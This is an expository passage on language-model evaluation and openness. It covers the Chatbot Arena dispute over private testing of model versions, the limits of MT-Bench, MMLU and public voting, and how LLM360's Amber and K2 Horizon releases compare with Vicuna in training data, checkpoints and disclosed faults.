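Each side has a point about the rules. The policy that LMSYS published in 2024 allows anonymous tests of unreleased models, with the results going privately to their makers. It does not mention testing dozens of versions at once, and Arena promised to make that explicit. The two sides' data are closer than they appear. Arena said that open models had 40.9% of the battles, while Singh and colleagues give 29.7% for open-weights models and 8.9% for fully open ones, a total of 38.6%.

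An 11-point advantage is small, giving a model an expected score of 51.6% against an equal. But Lambert had noted in 2024 that the top four models were almost evenly matched, so 11 points could still decide which came first. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, complained that Arena's initial response on Twitter avoided the main issue of companies choosing their best score and hiding the rest. In a longer reply, Arena promised to label a score provisional until it had 2,000 new votes if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. It didn't adopt the critics' main proposal, to publish every score.

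### What each method can measure

The gap between two versions of Vicuna depended heavily on the test used. Zheng and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter Vicuna on only 3,000 selected conversations and another on their full dataset, which had 77 times as much text. GPT-4 gave them almost identical marks on MT-Bench, 5.95 and 6.00 out of 10, but they scored 37.3 and 47.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. A model judge can cheaply predict which answers people will like, but here its marks did not reflect a large difference in knowledge.

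The exam, conversely, does not detect poor conversation. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 47.0 on it, the same as the better of those two Vicunas, but GPT-4 gave it only 2.61 on MT-Bench because it was poor at conversation. The exam results also differ from those behind the criticism of imitation. Gudibande and colleagues found that training on ChatGPT's answers did not improve MMLU scores, whereas Vicuna's scores rose as its dataset grew. They used at most 150 million tokens and the Vicuna team used 370 million, which may explain the disagreement.

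Public voting can keep up with hundreds of models and a constant supply of new questions. It measures the preferences of people who choose to visit the site, and in 2024 these were probably mostly enthusiasts and researchers. Chiang and colleagues also acknowledged that the voting ignored safety. Experts with search engines catch more errors, but they needed three to five minutes for each comparison.

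The "90%" has no stable meaning under any of these methods. The 13-billion-parameter Vicuna trained on the full dataset scored 80% as high as GPT-3.5 on MT-Bench and 74% as high on MMLU. Elo ratings can't be used to calculate such a percentage, because only the differences between them are meaningful.

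## What carried over from Vicuna to LLM360

In December 2023 Xing and 27 co-authors launched LLM360, a project to publish language models with the data, code and records of their training. *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) presented the project's first two models, Amber and CrystalCoder, both trained from scratch.

The evidence supports only a limited link between Vicuna and LLM360. Xing had advised on Vicuna earlier the same year, and both projects promoted openness. Two people worked on both, and the chat versions of Amber reused Vicuna's software and source of conversations. But LLM360's central idea was to open up pre-training, a stage that Vicuna's makers had skipped by starting from LLaMA.

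### People and tools in common

Xing and Yonghao Zhuang, his doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, are the only members of the Vicuna team among LLM360's 28 authors. Xing's name comes last, where a supervisor is usually listed. Twenty-two of the authors worked at MBZUAI or at Petuum, the company Xing founded, and none gave Berkeley or Stanford as an affiliation. On Vicuna, Xing was the only author from MBZUAI. According to Middle East AI News' *New framework for open-source LLMs*, LLM360 also had a different outside partner, Cerebras Systems, a Californian maker of AI supercomputers.

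The clearest technical link is in Amber's chat versions. Liu and colleagues trained AmberChat with FastChat, the Vicuna team's software, for three epochs (passes over the training examples) on eight A100 GPUs. Vicuna was also trained on eight A100s, and both teams used FSDP to split the model across them. But AmberChat was trained on different examples, the instructions used for another chatbot, WizardLM.

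AmberSafe, a version with extra safety training, has a closer tie to Vicuna's data. The team first trained it on about 90,000 ShareGPT conversations, then used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give the answer people preferred and less likely to give the one they rejected. In an early experiment, they also trained Amber on the ShareGPT conversations alone, which was roughly Vicuna's training method applied to a different base model. The resulting model scored well above the original Amber on tests.

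None of this required much contact with the Vicuna team. Anyone could use FastChat for free. LMSYS never released Vicuna's cleaned conversations, so the LLM360 team presumably used a copy of ShareGPT that someone else had posted. Zhuang may have recommended FastChat, but a team without him could easily have chosen it too.

### A different complaint about secrecy

Liu and colleagues call Pythia the closest project to their own. Pythia is a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training). These let researchers follow a model's development, but Pythia was trained on only about 300 billion tokens, and by late 2023 new models were usually trained on more than a trillion. The team wanted to let researchers study these newer models in the same way. Liu and colleagues do not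 mention Vicuna in their discussion of earlier work.

The LLM360 paper says the project was motivated by makers of newer models disclosing less and less. It compares 14 earlier models on seven items, including the training code, intermediate checkpoints and training data. Pythia's makers had released all seven. Meta had released two for LLaMA, the training settings and the mixture of data sources, but only the settings for Llama 2. The makers of Mistral and Yi, both from autumn 2023, had released none. The trend is clearer among the strongest models. The exceptions, such as OpenLLaMA, whose makers released five of the seven items in May 2023, came from groups that had set out to be open.

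Outsiders rebuilt LLaMA's dataset from Meta's description and trained new models on it, but these did not fully match LLaMA's scores. Meta had withheld its data-processing code, and something in that processing, or in the training, evidently mattered. Vicuna was built on LLaMA, so the same information was missing for Vicuna.

LMSYS had also complained about secrecy, in its case OpenAI's, and responded by building a chatbot on an open-weights model. Liu and colleagues objected to open-weights releases that did not disclose the training. One could read their objection as a lesson from Vicuna, which outsiders could not fully reproduce.

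Neither Xing nor anyone else on the two teams appears to have drawn that lesson publicly. MBZUAI's *Institute of Foundation Models* lists LLM360 and Vicuna one after the other, as separate projects. In November 2023, a month before LLM360's launch, MBZUAI (2023) still praised Vicuna mainly for its low cost and carbon footprint. The government's review of the year, Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence publishes 530 papers in 2023*, also names both projects and lists different partners for each.

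Xing came closest to linking the two projects in the abstract for a Stanford talk, *Toward Next Generation AI Systems Beyond Lingual Intelligence* (Xing, 2025). He wrote that how large language models are produced remains "not very accessible" to most researchers, and offered to share his experience of making them from scratch. That fits LLM360's purpose well but fits Vicuna poorly, since Vicuna was not made from scratch.

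More of the publicity carried over than the research. MBZUAI had promoted Vicuna as cheap and sustainable, and Inc. Arabia's *Mohamed bin Zayed University Unveils K2-65B LLM* described a later LLM360 model in almost the same words. But Vicuna's savings came from skipping pre-training, whereas LLM360's makers paid for pre-training themselves, hoping to spare other groups from repeating it.

### What "open" included

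The following table compares what outsiders received for Vicuna, Amber and K2 Horizon, the latest models in the LLM360 line.

| | Vicuna (2023) | Amber (2023) | K2 Horizon (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes, at first only as differences from LLaMA | Yes | Yes, for six models |
| Fine-tuning code | Yes, in FastChat | Yes, using FastChat for AmberChat | Yes |
| Pre-training code | No, Meta withheld LLaMA's | Yes | Yes |
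| Pre-training data | No, Meta disclosed only the mixture | Yes, in training order | 21.6 terabytes listed, in five datasets |
| Data for later training | No | Existing datasets, named in the paper | Mainly code for regenerating it |
| Intermediate checkpoints | No | 360 | 380 |
| Training logs | None known | Yes | Yes, for 58 runs |

LMSYS could have released its conversations, but it could fill the pre-training gaps in Vicuna's column only by pre-training a new model.

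### Amber and its faults

Amber is a close imitation of LLaMA's smallest version. It has the same architecture and 6.7 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues followed Meta's published training settings as closely as they could. For data, they combined existing public collections of web pages, code, books and articles without further cleaning. They shuffled the resulting 1.26 trillion tokens, cut them into 360 equal chunks of about 3.5 billion, and saved a checkpoint for each chunk. The project's name refers both to these 360 chunks and to showing a model from all angles.

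The training ran on 224 A100s and processed about 582,000 tokens a second. At that speed, the whole dataset would take 25 days without interruptions, or roughly 134,500 GPU-hours. LMSYS had quoted almost exactly the same number of GPU-hours for pre-training the LLaMA model on which the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna was built. Liu and colleagues thank MBZUAI and Cerebras for providing the computers, so MBZUAI's material contribution is much clearer here than in LMSYS's donor lists.

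Amber did worse than LLaMA-7B, averaging 45.2 against 49.7 on four standard tests of school science, common sense, academic knowledge and resistance to popular falsehoods. Liu and colleagues attributed much of the gap to Meta not disclosing its exact dataset. CrystalCoder, a model of about the same size, offers some support for this. The team mixed its English text and code more carefully and trained the model on them in three stages, and it averaged 50.9, slightly above LLaMA. The comparison is imperfect because CrystalCoder's design also differed in several details and Amber's training had faults.

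The team disclosed three of these faults:

- **Failed data chunks.** In four of the 360 chunks, the training error stopped being a valid number, a failure known as NaN loss. The team skipped those chunks and tried them again later, but they failed wherever they came in the sequence. It finished the planned schedule by repeating the first four chunks instead.
- **Unsaved optimizer states.** The optimizer is the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and it keeps running averages of recent adjustments to decide how large the next ones should be. The team saved the parameters but not these averages, so every restart from a checkpoint wiped them. Liu and colleagues suspect that this may have caused the NaN failures.
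- **Rounded checkpoints.** Early in training, the software saved the parameters at 16-bit precision although the training itself used 32 bits. Some accuracy may have been lost at each restart.

The paper is inconsistent about the second fault. Its model comparison lists Amber's optimizer states as released, and its conclusion includes optimizer states among the project's releases, but the section on faults shows that the team never saved Amber's. Outsiders can therefore inspect the model at 360 points in its training but cannot resume training exactly as an uninterrupted run would have continued.

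Amber's value for research lies more in the checkpoints than in its scores. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with a study of memorization, which matters because a model that repeats its training text may leak private information. They took 1,000 sequences from each of the 360 chunks, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and compared its next 32 tokens with the original. The score is the share that match:

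score(k, l) = (1 / l) × Σ 1[S_(k+i) = G_(k+i)], summed from i = 1 to l

Here *k* is the length of the prompt and *l* the length of the continuation, both 32 tokens. S is the original text and G the generated one, and the bracket equals 1 when the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. If 24 of the 32 tokens match, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the model reproduced the passage exactly.

Amber reproduced more than 1% of the sampled sequences exactly, and the share grew during training. Each checkpoint had memorized the chunk of data it was most recently trained on much better than earlier chunks. Memorization of a given chunk then fell slightly before rising again, even though the model was training on other text. Checkpoints also tended to memorize the same sequences.

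Nobody outside Meta could have run this study on LLaMA, or on the knowledge Vicuna inherited from it. The study requires the checkpoints and the order of the data, which together show which passages the model had already been trained on at each point. Pythia's releases had allowed similar work on smaller training runs, and Liu and colleagues took their measure from one such study.

### From K2-65B to K2 Horizon

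Liu and colleagues had promised a much larger model, and in 2024 MBZUAI and Petuum released K2-65B under the Apache 2.0 licence as part of LLM360. K2-V2 followed in December 2025. LLM360's *K2-V2* contains a base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and three datasets.

By then the work had moved into MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM). IFM dates its launch to May 2025 and has laboratories in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. The institute was already active that January, when *Towards Truly Open, Language-Specific, Safe, Factual, and Specialized Large Language Models* (Nakov, 2025) described its work on transparent models as based on LLM360. Preslav Nakov is a professor at MBZUAI and one of LLM360's authors. LLM360's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, now directs visitors to IFM's account.

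IFM released K2 Horizon, a set of six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, on 3 September 2026. The largest model uses only about 23 billion of its parameters for each token. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a technical report from that November, states that the release follows LLM360's definition of open source. The report's two contacts are Xing and Zhengzhong Liu, who was first author on the LLM360 paper.

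The team's largest model ranked first or second among five recent open-weights models on most tests of coding and using software tools to complete tasks, but it was weaker at expert-level science. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 47 points on a general index, 30 more than the model's predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026).

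The models came out before all of their training data and code did. Headlines about the launch included Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). The next day, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *K2 Horizon*, an article for the German site KIberblick, that the links to two datasets, one for pre-training and one for the stage after it, did not give access, and that both datasets were missing from IFM's public list. According to the largest model's description, its intermediate checkpoints, data and training code would come later. IFM's *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF* carried a similar note about the final checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model.

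In the November report, the K2 Team links to 380 checkpoints and to 21.6 terabytes of training data in five datasets, with different names from the two that Cornelißen tried. At least part of this data is readable, since the page for *TxT360 v2*, the web text dataset, shows sample passages with their source addresses and collection dates. This lets outsiders trace the text a model was trained on, which they could never do with Vicuna. The page for IFM's *SFT-Reasoning* had no usable files in early September, though the November report lists 159 gigabytes there. The pre-training data is therefore probably available now, but nobody outside the institute seems to have checked all five datasets since the report.

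Researchers can also compare the models more carefully than usual. Four of the six were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe, so differences between them are more likely to come from size or design than from data. The team also released training logs for all six.

The main gap is in the data for the later stages. Mid-training comes between pre-training and fine-tuning. In it, the model continues to predict text, but from a more carefully chosen selection with longer documents and more examples of reasoning and tool use. For mid-training and the final stage, the team offers the programs that filtered or generated the data, called pipelines, and says others can use them to regenerate it. IFM's wording at the launch allowed for this, since it promised "training data or detailed data-construction recipes".

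LLM360's original definition required the exact pre-training data, so K2 Horizon can meet it without releasing the rest of its training data. But mid-training alone used about 1.9 trillion tokens for the largest model, more than Amber's entire dataset. Language models also tend to produce different text each time, so rerunning the pipelines is unlikely to recreate the same data. Outsiders can study how the team made this data and produce something similar, but they can't search the original for private information or leaked test questions.
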